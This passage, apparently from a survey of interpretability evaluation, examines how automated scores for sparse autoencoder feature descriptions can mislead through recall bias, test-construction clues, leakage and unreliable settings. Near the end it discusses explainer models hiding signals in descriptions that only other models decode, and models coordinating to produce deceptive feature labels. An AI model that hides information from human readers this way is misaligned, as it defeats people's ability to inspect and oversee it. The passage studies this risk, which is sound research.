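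| Non-activating texts that contain "stop" | Score of "the word 'stop'" | Score of "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The narrow description's mistake always lowers its score, because the test includes activating texts by design and half of them contain "won't". The broad description's mistake lowers its score only if the test also includes non-activating texts, or negatives, that match the description. This asymmetry is called recall bias.

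Adding more random negatives doesn't help much. Suppose one text in 200 contains "stop" without activating the feature. Ten random negatives would then include no such text 95 percent of the time, and a hundred would include none 61 percent of the time. If one of the hundred is such a text, accepting it lowers the score by only 0.005.

Recall bias is common in practice. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked descriptions against regular expressions, exact patterns that a program can match to text. About half of the descriptions had an F1 score of at least 99.5 percent, where F1 is 2PR / (P + R), P is precision and R is recall. The other half were too broad to varying degrees. The paper points out that a dataset can hide this error completely. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset never contains "Tom" anywhere else, the explainer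 will probably write "Tom" and the description will get a perfect score.

The choice of activating texts also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations writes more specific descriptions, which are better at rejecting non-activating texts but miss many weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activations lead to descriptions that cover more but are sometimes too broad. A test that used only the strongest activations would not show that the specific descriptions miss weaker ones.

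As in Hase and Bansal's human experiments, the simulator in detection has to give an answer for every text. A description therefore can't gain by applying to only a few items, as Anchor explanations did when students could answer "I don't know". Hase and Bansal also balanced correct and incorrect model outputs, whereas a detection set with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts balances only the answers. Matching their design would require that half of the texts that fit the description not activate the feature.

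### Finding harder negatives

Several groups have tried to supply such texts. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses similarity to find close negatives, which are more effective at refuting descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI looked for them among texts that activate other features whose directions in the autoencoder are close to that of the tested feature. These texts are likely to resemble the ones that activate the tested feature. But similar features may also fire on the same texts, and EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this, so it left the results in an appendix. It also suggested editing activating texts, for example by replacing the activating word with a synonym on which the feature doesn't fire. That would resemble the human counterfactual test.

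In generation scoring, a language model instead reads the description and writes ten texts that should activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. Because each text is written to fit the description, the score measures precision directly. EleutherAI found that for a significant fraction of descriptions, none of the sentences activated the feature, possibly because the descriptions missed some critical context or the model wrote poor examples.

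Generation scoring is biased towards narrow descriptions. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but its description mentions only "don't". A model given that description would write ten sentences containing "don't stop", all ten would activate the feature, and the score would not reflect the omission. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* identifies this as a general limitation of evaluations that rely on generated inputs and advises against using them alone.

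Harder negatives also change what the score means. With 10 negatives that all contain "stop", the broad description gets 0.5, the same as a simulator that accepts everything, although it would be right about nearly every text in an ordinary sample. A low score on close negatives shows that a description fails to separate the texts the feature responds to from similar ones, but not how often the description would be wrong on everyday text. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both chose their negatives in the same way.

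### Sanity checks for scoring formulas

The formula that turns answers into a score can also be flawed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests how 18 formulas respond to two deliberate labeling errors. The missing labels test starts with the list of inputs that fit a unit's description and deletes about half of them at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds about as many wrong inputs as there are right ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable formula should give a lower score in both cases.

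The researchers ran the tests on units from image and language models and on idealized units that match a concept perfectly. A formula passed if the score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of the units in every test. The table gives the percentage of real units for which the score fell.

| Formula | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
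| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Pearson correlation on top-and-random sets | 87.8 | 60.3 |

Cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union also passed, along with F1 and Pearson correlation. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, failed the extra labels test much as balanced accuracy did.

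Balanced accuracy fails because most units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 texts, and its description accepts those 100 and another 100 by mistake. The description is wrong about half of the texts it accepts, but it rejects 99,800 of the 99,900 non-activating texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Its F1 is 0.67. For units that fired on more than 10 percent of inputs, every formula except recall passed the extra labels test.

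Switching detection to F1 would not solve the problem. In this example, a random sample of 100 non-activating texts contains a false alarm only about one time in ten, so F1 would usually be 1.0 as well. F1 passed the sanity check on inputs that included non-activating ones at their natural frequency, but a detection set includes far too few of them. Pearson correlation likewise passed on ordinary samples and failed on top-and-random ones. Hase and Bansal could rely on plain accuracy because they had balanced their items.

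*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also compares the formulas on neurons whose function is already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, each of which stands for one class. A good formula should rank the right descriptions above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and recall 0.67. Pearson correlation averaged only 0.66 when computed on top-and-random sets. Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1 here, despite failing a sanity check. The sanity check tests whether a formula detects a specific mistake, while this comparison tests whether it separates concepts that may be quite unlike each other.

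### Features that stay silent on texts like their own

Tests of descriptions usually treat the feature as fixed and look for faults in the description. But a feature may itself respond to only some of the texts that share a pattern, so that no short description would be precise. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples:

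1. They collected 15 short passages that activate the feature.
2. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, without a description, and had it write 10 new passages with the same shared traits.
3. They ran the new passages through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of them that activated it.

They left the description out of the prompt so that a bad description couldn't make a feature look insensitive. When they had included automatically written descriptions, fewer of the new texts activated the feature because, they thought, the descriptions were sometimes too general.

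The main sample came from an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 did not fire on any of the new texts. For three of these, the reason may be that the new passages began with the words meant to activate the feature, so there was no context before them.

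Annotators checked whether the texts were similar by comparing new passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the new passages came from. They judged 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it. The sample was small (62 generated texts and 24 real ones), and at least one of the three researchers helped with the annotation.

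A text that fits a feature's pattern without activating the feature is a false alarm for any description of that pattern. Sensitivity, as Tian and colleagues define it, is therefore close to the precision of an ideal description. A random sample of non-activating texts is unlikely to contain such false alarms, so a description can score high even when the feature's sensitivity is zero. A comparable case in the human experiments is a plainly favorable review that the classifier labels negative. Hase and Bansal's balancing guaranteed that the test items included such reviews.

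Only about 6 percent of the well-described features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but the true share may be higher. The study excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples or that often stopped firing when their examples were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which, for example, a feature for math doesn't fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead.

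### Many features, one description

Even an accurate description may fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that researchers had described by hand in two language models. The researchers had used only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1 percent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features in 18 layers. McCann calculates that identifying one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information and that a description supplies 6.65 of them, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

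Detection can't reveal this problem, because it scores one feature at a time. McCann proves that if two features fire on the same test texts and have the same description, their scores must be identical, because the simulator's task and the correct answers are the same for both. Real features that share a description rarely fire on exactly the same texts. McCann expects their scores to be similar anyway, but didn't run a detection test to check.

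Besides the "stop" feature, there could be a second feature that fires on "stop" only in phrases such as "bus stop", so that the two never fire on the same use of the word. An explainer might describe both as "the word 'stop'", and with random negatives each description could still score 1.0.

McCann proposes a discrimination score based on pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates the feature but not a similar feature, and the other activates the similar feature but not the original. The simulator reads the description and estimates how likely the feature is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher probability to the text that activates the feature. The description "the word 'stop'" fits "don't stop" and "bus stop" equally well, so on such a pair the simulator could only guess and would be right about half the time. With eight similar features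 and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

A simpler proposal is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the description, but this seems too crude. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01, although the description may be true. The score would also fall whenever someone gave the same description to a feature in another layer or model, which does not change what the first feature does. A researcher who knows a feature's layer has already ruled out many of the other features with that description.

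The 82.1 percent may not be typical either. The most common descriptions in McCann's data are nearly all about grammar, such as "plural animate nouns" and "promotes singular verbs", so the researchers probably weren't describing a random sample of features. McCann makes the plausible but untested prediction that automatic descriptions will collide at least as often as human ones, because explainers write short phrases and work from fewer examples.

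The human experiments faced a similar problem, since an explanation may only describe how any competent classifier would behave. Balanced items guard against this, and Hong and Roth checked for it in language models by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Pairs of texts that separate one feature from a similar one would serve the same purpose for features.

### How much the settings change the scores

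Two teams using the same formula may score the same feature differently because they drew different texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one setting at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the description. They did this for features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used the same simulator throughout.

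To measure how well the scores held up, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes across settings. An ICC near 1 means scores mostly reflect differences between features, and one near 0 means they mostly reflect the setting or chance. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The table shows the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

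| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable of the three scores overall, and it hardly changed when the researchers reworded a description. Fuzzing changed even with rewording, which shouldn't matter if the meaning stays the same. None of the scores was stable across random draws. With detection and simulation, the ten or twenty best features in one draw overlapped with the best in another about as much as expected by chance.

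The effect of changing the collection of texts is harder to interpret. A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on computer code may be specific to Wikipedia's subjects. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, and specialization is unlikely to explain that difference, because van der Ben and colleagues describe both of these large collections as general web text.

Most of this did not show in the average scores. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections. An ICC can also be low when the features differ little from each other, because modest noise is then enough to reorder them. The scores are therefore more reliable for estimating the average of a whole autoencoder than for picking out its ten best features.

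Averages are still a weak basis for choosing between types of autoencoder. The four settings together accounted for more of the variation in every score than the type of autoencoder did. For detection on Apertus, the collection of texts accounted for 50 percent and the type of autoencoder for 11 percent, its largest share in the study. Which type did better also depended on the score. Two types on Pythia differed by 0.44 standard deviations by simulation, but by almost zero by fuzzing. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, and found two of its measures too unreliable to use at their standard settings.

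van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting how far the scores agree, along with the texts and models used. Repetition makes chance visible but doesn't remove recall bias. Their detection test used random negatives, and on such a test "the word 'stop'" would get about the same high score in every draw.

Hase and Bansal tested people before and after showing them explanations. This reduced the effect of which inputs were sampled, because inputs that happened to be easy were easy in both rounds. A detection score comes from a single round, so an easy set of texts raises it directly.

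## Checking that the description, and not something else, produces the score

A score from a single round doesn't show how well the simulator would have done without the description. When a simulator reads a description and scores 0.84, part of that score may come from how the researchers built the test or from what the simulator already knew. In two papers from September and October 2026, Chen measured the effect of how researchers build tests for units, and Poché and colleagues measured the effect of prior knowledge in tests of a classifier's decisions.

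### Rules that ignore the description

An explanation-free rule answers the test items without reading the description. The rules that Chen tried don't read the texts either, and use only facts about how an item was built, such as which tokens are marked, how many are marked, or where a text comes in a list. If a rule like this does well, the answers can be worked out from how the items were built.

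Chen looked for such clues in fuzzing, the test in which a simulator judges whether the marks in a text are on the right tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features and their descriptions, keeps the results of many fuzzing tests. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the feature and 5 that don't. The activating texts are 17-token extracts centered on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak nearly always falls on the ninth token. The software marks the peak and any other token that reaches 30 percent of it. In the other five, it marks tokens at random positions, but it restarts its random-number generator from the same seed for each text. The marks therefore land in the same places every time, and those places almost never include the ninth token.

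Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked is therefore nearly always correct. Across 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models given the descriptions averaged 0.838 on the same tests.

This comparison is uncertain because Neuronpedia kept the texts, the activations and the models' answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the website had used. If the marks in the non-activating texts were actually in different places each time, about one such text in five would have a mark on the ninth token. The rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 stored runs, about what chance would produce.

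Another of Chen's rules doesn't depend on the seed. The software gives every non-activating text in a test the same number of marks, usually more than the activating texts have (3.6 against 1.9 on average). The rule is to answer "no" for texts with exactly that number of marks, and it scored 0.969.

Other software gives different clues. Newer Neuronpedia tests for Google's Gemma 2 model use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere, and there the center-token rule scored 0.552, little better than guessing. But the counting rule scored 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, although this result covers only 27 runs on 12 features. EleutherAI's current software, called delphi, marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating text, and only 4.3 percent of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that says "yes" unless the 25th token has a mark scores

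½ × (0.957 + 1) ≈ 0.98

Chen proves a limit on what any rule that reads only the marks can score:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, or total variation distance, is the largest difference, over all properties of the marks, between the share of activating texts that have the property and the share of non-activating texts that have it. One such property is "there is a mark on the 25th token". In delphi, TV is at least 0.957. If delphi gave each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text, TV would be 0, and any rule that used only the marks would be guessing. Chen proposes this remedy but has not built or tested it.

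Centered extracts would also make simulation easy. Predicting 1 on the middle token and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations of the 500 features. The correlation is high because many features fire mainly on the middle token. If a feature fired equally strongly on the middle token of 20 of the 25 extracts and nowhere else, this prediction would have a correlation of 0.89.

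### Picking out the right texts

OpenAI's simulation test for GPT-2's neurons contains a different clue, the order of the texts. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating texts before the five random ones. Chen's rule predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every token in the others. On 400 neurons, the rule had an average score of 0.227, while GPT-4 averaged 0.160 with the descriptions. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of those neurons.

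An invented example shows why a rule that can't pick out individual tokens scores so well. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 on one four-token text and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. Predicting 1 for every token in the first text and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.38, although the prediction doesn't show where in the first text the neuron fires.

The formula that splits a simulation score into within-text and between-text parts gives the maximum score for a rule that assigns every token in a text the same value. Such a rule's score has no within-text part, so it equals r_b · η and can't exceed η. Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between texts. On these neurons η averaged 0.288, so someone who knew only each text's average activation could score almost twice as high as GPT-4.

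Chen thought of the first-five rule after seeing the data, which makes the rule look somewhat better than one chosen beforehand would. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this clue. The result shows that 0.160 is a low score on a test that so heavily rewards recognizing the right texts, and that such a score doesn't demonstrate skill at finding tokens.

Scoring on random texts alone would remove most of the advantage. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this the true test when samples are large, but warns that small random samples underestimate how well a description works. A researcher who can't score large samples can keep the mixture and report the within-text correlation, r_w, beside the score, as Chen recommends.

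### Shuffled descriptions and cleaner texts

These rules show which clues a test gives away, but not whether a particular simulator uses them. The shuffled-description control checks this more directly. The researcher gives the same simulator the same texts with another unit's description, then compares the two scores. A blank description is a worse control because a simulator can't sensibly judge whether a token fits a description that isn't there.

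Paulo and colleagues had already plotted the scores of random descriptions next to those of real ones. They also built a similar comparison into a method they called surprisal scoring. A language model reads a text x after the real description z, and again after a fixed dummy description z̃. The value of the description for that text is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃)

which is positive if the description makes the text easier to predict. A good description should have a higher value on activating texts than on others. Of the scoring methods that Paulo and colleagues compared, this one agreed least with the rest, and they thought their version of it could be improved.

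Chen used shuffled descriptions on texts designed to have no position clue. For 49 features of GPT-2 small, he cut 64-token extracts from ordinary web pages, five of which activated the feature and five of which were random. The peak fell at a random place in each activating extract. (The extracts also need the marker that GPT-2 expects at the start of a text. Without it, activations recomputed on Neuronpedia's extracts had a median correlation of only 0.082 with the stored ones. With the marker, the figure was 0.978.)

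The simulators were again Jev and Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares their average simulation scores with the alternatives. "Best simple rule" is the best single position on the web extracts and the first-five rule on OpenAI's neurons, both chosen after seeing the data.

| Test and simulator | Real description | Shuffled description | Best simple rule | Knowing each text's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
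| Web extracts, Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Web extracts, Llama | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| OpenAI's neurons, Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 | 0.288 |

On the web extracts, both simulators used the descriptions. Jev scored higher with the real description than with a shuffled one on 46 of the 49 features, and Llama did so on 41. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from finding the right tokens within a text and only 0.045 from telling the texts apart, so the mixture of top and random texts didn't account for most of the score. Llama's result is less secure, because picking the best position separately for each feature, using the true activations, scored about as well. In detection on Neuronpedia's texts, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the real descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

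The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the two controls disagree. Jev's score on OpenAI's neurons almost disappears when the descriptions are shuffled, but the first-five rule still scores higher than Jev. Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it passes both controls. This seems stricter than necessary for showing that the description matters, since shuffling already shows that. But losing to the first-five rule is a good reason not to read much into the size of the score, or into small differences between simulators, on items where a rule can do so well.

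The shuffled-description control can also miss descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would score perfectly against random texts, and the score would fall to about 0.5 if a description of French verbs replaced it, so it would pass the control. A random swap can also give a feature the same description it already had. Among McCann's hand-described features, this would happen to a "plural nouns" feature about 14 percent of the time.

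### Whether the clues change the conclusions

An easy test could raise every feature's score without changing which features look best. To check this, Chen compared Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's centered extracts and on the web extracts. The average fell from 0.478 on the centered extracts to 0.331 on the web extracts, where 44 of the features scored lower. The web extracts are also longer and include a larger share of random texts, so the position clue may not account for the whole drop.

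The order of the features changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. Jev's scores on the centered extracts had a rank correlation of 0.512 with how well the middle-token rule did on each feature. Before running the analysis, Chen had decided to conclude that the clue distorted the ranking only if the second correlation was reliably higher than the first. The second was lower, so Chen concluded that the clue exists but that nobody has shown it to reorder features.

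There is also little sign that the language models behind Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores followed the center-token clue. The three models Chen checked were mostly right even when the clue pointed to the wrong answer. They accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating texts without a mark in the middle, and rejected all 5 non-activating texts with one. Sixteen items per model is a very small sample, though. The models also did better on features where the counting rule did better (a rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have used the number of marks, or the models and the rule may both do well on features that fire sharply.

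A simulator trained on such data could learn from more than the descriptions. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's extracts to predict which tokens a feature fires on. It scored 0.526 on new features, and an identical model trained without descriptions scored 0.438. On the web extracts, the first model's score fell to 0.193. Both models had the texts as input, so they may have learned what kinds of tokens tend to make features fire and where the peak usually falls.

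The reassuring result about rankings comes from one simulator and 49 features of one autoencoder. When Chen tried the same procedure on artificial scores, it detected a distortion reliably only if the position clue made up about 70 percent of the mixture, so a milder effect could easily have been missed. He planned to test a current large language model as a simulator but didn't. Random variation also makes a clue's effect hard to see. van der Ben and colleagues found that drawing new texts reshuffled the top features, and Chen found that two halves of the same test gave different best descriptions for a feature about as often as the two different tests did.

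### Test texts that the explainer has seen

A description can also score well because it fits the texts it was based on. In delphi, the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature, because the software reset its random-number generator to the same seed before selecting each set. Chen noticed this while reproducing the software's sampling but does not estimate its effect.

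Testing a description on texts the explainer saw probably inflates its score by a modest but not negligible amount. Suppose a description fits all 10 of the texts the explainer saw and 28 of the other 40. It would score 38 out of 50, or 76 percent, but only 70 percent on new texts. Reusing the explainer's texts also favors descriptions that are too narrow, because an explainer that lists what it saw is guaranteed some correct answers.

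*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* says that the texts used to write a description should not overlap with those used to test it. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), OpenAI's original procedure already followed this rule, since the simulator's top-activating texts were not the ones GPT-4 had read when writing the description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the two sets from different articles, so that passages from the same article can't appear in both. It also has Qwen and Mistral test each other's descriptions, which guards against the private codes that Oikarinen and Weng worried about.

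### Simulators that can do the task themselves

Explanations of a classifier's decisions raise another problem, because a language model can often classify the texts itself. Poché and colleagues repeated the ConSim experiment with six datasets and four simulators. In this experiment, a simulator studies examples and explanations and then predicts a classifier's outputs on new texts. Even when a simulator saw only the task description and the class names, it matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets.

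A score of 70 percent without an explanation is surprising because half of the test items were errors by the classifier, so always giving the correct label would score only 50 percent. To reach 70 percent, a simulator must agree with the classifier on at least 20 of the 50 errors in every 100 items. Language models and classifiers may misclassify the same texts, or some of the errors may be texts whose official label is questionable. In either case, the agreement does not come from an explanation.

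The simulators behaved differently on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. With only the class names, they gave the correct label more than 90 percent of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. Explanations changed little, and their predictions still followed the correct labels.

Over all the datasets, concept-based explanations raised the scores of three simulators by about one to three points over the same prompts without them. Highlighted words and written justifications helped less or not at all. With the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the score, though one of these drops could be due to chance.

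The content of the explanations made surprisingly little difference. In one task, the classifier used biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method's main concept for dentists was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which it listed as evidence against someone being a dentist. Both methods averaged 0.712.

Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators rely mostly on what they already know about the task and use explanations only for small corrections. This fits their finding that explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with easily confused classes, such as anger and annoyance. But they note that their results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations, and the explanations may have contained little useful information. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even outputs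 they disagreed with, generally lowered the scores.

None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning. The datasets are also well known and were probably in the models' training data. A larger model that reasons might make better use of an explanation, but it might also need it less, so it isn't obvious which way the result would change.

### Explanations that reveal the hidden labels

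ConSim tries to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an explanation that should be worthless, in which the only concept for each class is the class's own name. If the classifier labels a biography "surgeon", for example, the explanation gives "surgeon" as the concept behind the decision.

With the class names visible, this explanation raised the average score by 0.002, a negligible amount. With the names hidden, it outscored every method in the experiment, finishing 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best genuine method, a sparse autoencoder. The simulator had learned from it that Class_0 means "surgeon" and could go back to judging the biographies itself.

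This resembles the leakage that Hase and colleagues adjusted for in 2020, but they adjusted for explanations that reveal the answer to one question. Here the explanation reveals what the labels mean, which helps on every later item, so leaving explanations out of the test items doesn't prevent the leak. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent it either, since "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentists almost as clearly. Some of the autoencoder's advantage under anonymization may therefore come from the same leak.

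### Which controls to run, and in what order

For descriptions of units, it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, because a failure there can make the expensive ones pointless.

1. **Compare the explainer's texts with the test texts.** If any appear in both, remove them and compute the score again. If it falls, part of it reflected how well the description fit the texts it came from.
2. **Run the explanation-free rules.** They need no language model. Try the position of each token, the position and number of the marks, and the order of the texts, and for a simulation score compute η as well. If every rule is close to chance, go on. If one does well, rebuild the items, for example with peaks in random places. If that isn't possible because the results are old, report the best rule beside the score and don't interpret the score's size.
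3. **Shuffle the descriptions, making sure that no unit receives a copy of its own.** If the score falls to chance, it depends on the description. If it stays high, only the difference between the two scores can be due to the description. If both scores are low, the description may be bad or the simulator may be unable to use it.
4. **If both are low, try the simulator on a unit whose function is known, with a correct description.** If it fails there too, replace the simulator. Chen ran into this with two small open models, which scored no better on OpenAI's neurons with real descriptions than with shuffled ones, although Jev could use the same descriptions. If the simulator succeeds on the known unit, the fault lies with the description, or the unit does nothing that a short description can capture.
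5. **If the real description does much better, make the non-activating texts harder.** *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses texts on which the feature is silent but a similar feature fires. A score that holds up shows that the description separates the feature from a close relative. A score that collapses suggests that the description is too broad.
6. **Repeat the test with newly drawn texts.** If the average is steady but the ranking changes, report the average and don't pick out the best features. Comparing the wording of the descriptions is no substitute, since van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed a great deal.

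A description can pass all six checks and still describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features received scores similar to those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder frozen during training. One such autoencoder averaged 0.88 on an automated test, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. A researcher who wants to claim that a feature reveals what a model has learned should therefore also score features from a randomized model. If those features score equally well, the descriptions may be accurate, but their scores are not evidence for that claim.

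Tests of a classifier's decisions need different controls. The first gives a simulator only the task and the class names, and tests it on a set of items, half of which the classifier got wrong. If the simulator scores about 50 percent and nearly always gives the correct label, it is solving the task. If it scores well above that, it shares the classifier's mistakes, and an explanation has less room to help. The second control adds example outputs but no explanations, so the contribution of the explanations is the gain over this score. If the class names are hidden, the researcher should also test an explanation that only names the classes. A method that scores no better than that explanation has not been shown to convey anything about how the classifier decides. The same explanations that helped three other simulators made Llama-3.1-8B worse, so a gain that appears with only one simulator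 may be specific to that simulator.

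## Whether a model's score shows that people would understand the description

A description that passes the controls in the last section lets a language model predict when a unit fires. But researchers write descriptions so that people can learn what is inside a model, and none of those controls involves a human reader, so it is an inference to conclude from a high score that people would understand the description. That inference can be badly wrong for explanations of a model's decisions. In Hong and Roth's study, language models gained far more from such explanations than students did.

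### How a person and a model may read the same words

A language model may know things that the reader doesn't. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a Transluce study, shows a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B whose most negative activations come in texts about Portland, Kent in Washington State, Puget Sound and the Strait of Juan de Fuca. Suppose the description were "places in the Pacific Northwest". A language model could probably apply it to all four texts, while a reader in another country might recognize only Portland. That reader would understand the description but, without a map, would predict the neuron's activity poorly.

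Technical vocabulary is a greater obstacle. One of Transluce's descriptions scored 0.83 but refers to terms from reinforcement learning, such as "off-policy", so a reader who has never studied the subject would learn little from it.

A language model may also make better use of vague wording than a person can. Atkinson and Feucht observe that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague. A simulator can fill the gaps with what it has learned about units in general. Chen's small model did something like this when it predicted activations without a description, though the position of the peak may also have helped. Atkinson and Feucht quote Huang and colleagues, who think explainers could perhaps write in a restricted form of English that leaves less room for interpretation. Huang and colleagues add that people would need training to read it, so a programming language might be better.

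Vague descriptions don't always score well, though. Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions of one neuron. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which a person could also use, scored 0.86.

Two language models may also share habits of phrasing. For instance, an explainer might write "formal language" whenever a unit fires on long words of Latin origin, and a simulator with similar training might read the phrase the same way, while a person would take it to mean something broader.

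Bills and colleagues found that their simulators had not reached human performance, so people may still be able to use a description with a low score.

### Descriptions that only models can decode

In the extreme case, an explainer would write descriptions containing information that a simulator can decode but a person can't see. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Suppose an explainer adds the word "notable" to the description of any neuron that fires on the last token of a word. A simulator that had learned this convention would correctly predict where the neuron fires, but a person would miss the signal.

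A code like this is unlikely to appear unless something rewards it. In the original OpenAI procedure, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions before they were scored, so there was little to reward a code. Transluce's procedure puts more pressure on descriptions to score well. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring one for each, and trained a new explainer on those. They then took 25 descriptions per neuron from the new explainer and again kept the highest-scoring one.

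Natural language autoencoders come from a paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on the inner workings of neural networks. One language model turns an internal state into text, which the paper describes as easy for a person to read. A second model turns the text back into an internal state for scoring, and the pair is trained mostly without supervision (Neuronpedia, 2026). A text can therefore score well if the second model can rebuild the state from it, even if a person could learn nothing from it.

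None of the studies of ordinary descriptions covered here reports a description that a simulator could decode and a person could not. This is weak evidence that such descriptions don't occur, because hardly anyone has given the same descriptions to both simulators and people. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels for features, so models are capable of something close to such a code. But deliberate deception is different from a code that emerges because scoring rewards it.

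There is also some indirect evidence that ordinary descriptions don't contain a code. Jev, which had no part in writing GPT-4's descriptions, used them at least as well as GPT-4 did. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording a description hardly changed its simulation or detection score, though rewording would probably have lowered the scores if they had depended on a code tied to particular words. Neither result covers explainers trained on high-scoring descriptions, which would be the most likely to use a code.

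### People who wrote, rated and chose descriptions

Several groups have involved people in testing descriptions of units, but not always by having them read the descriptions. To repeat the earlier simulation experiments on a unit, a person would have to read its description and predict when the unit fires.

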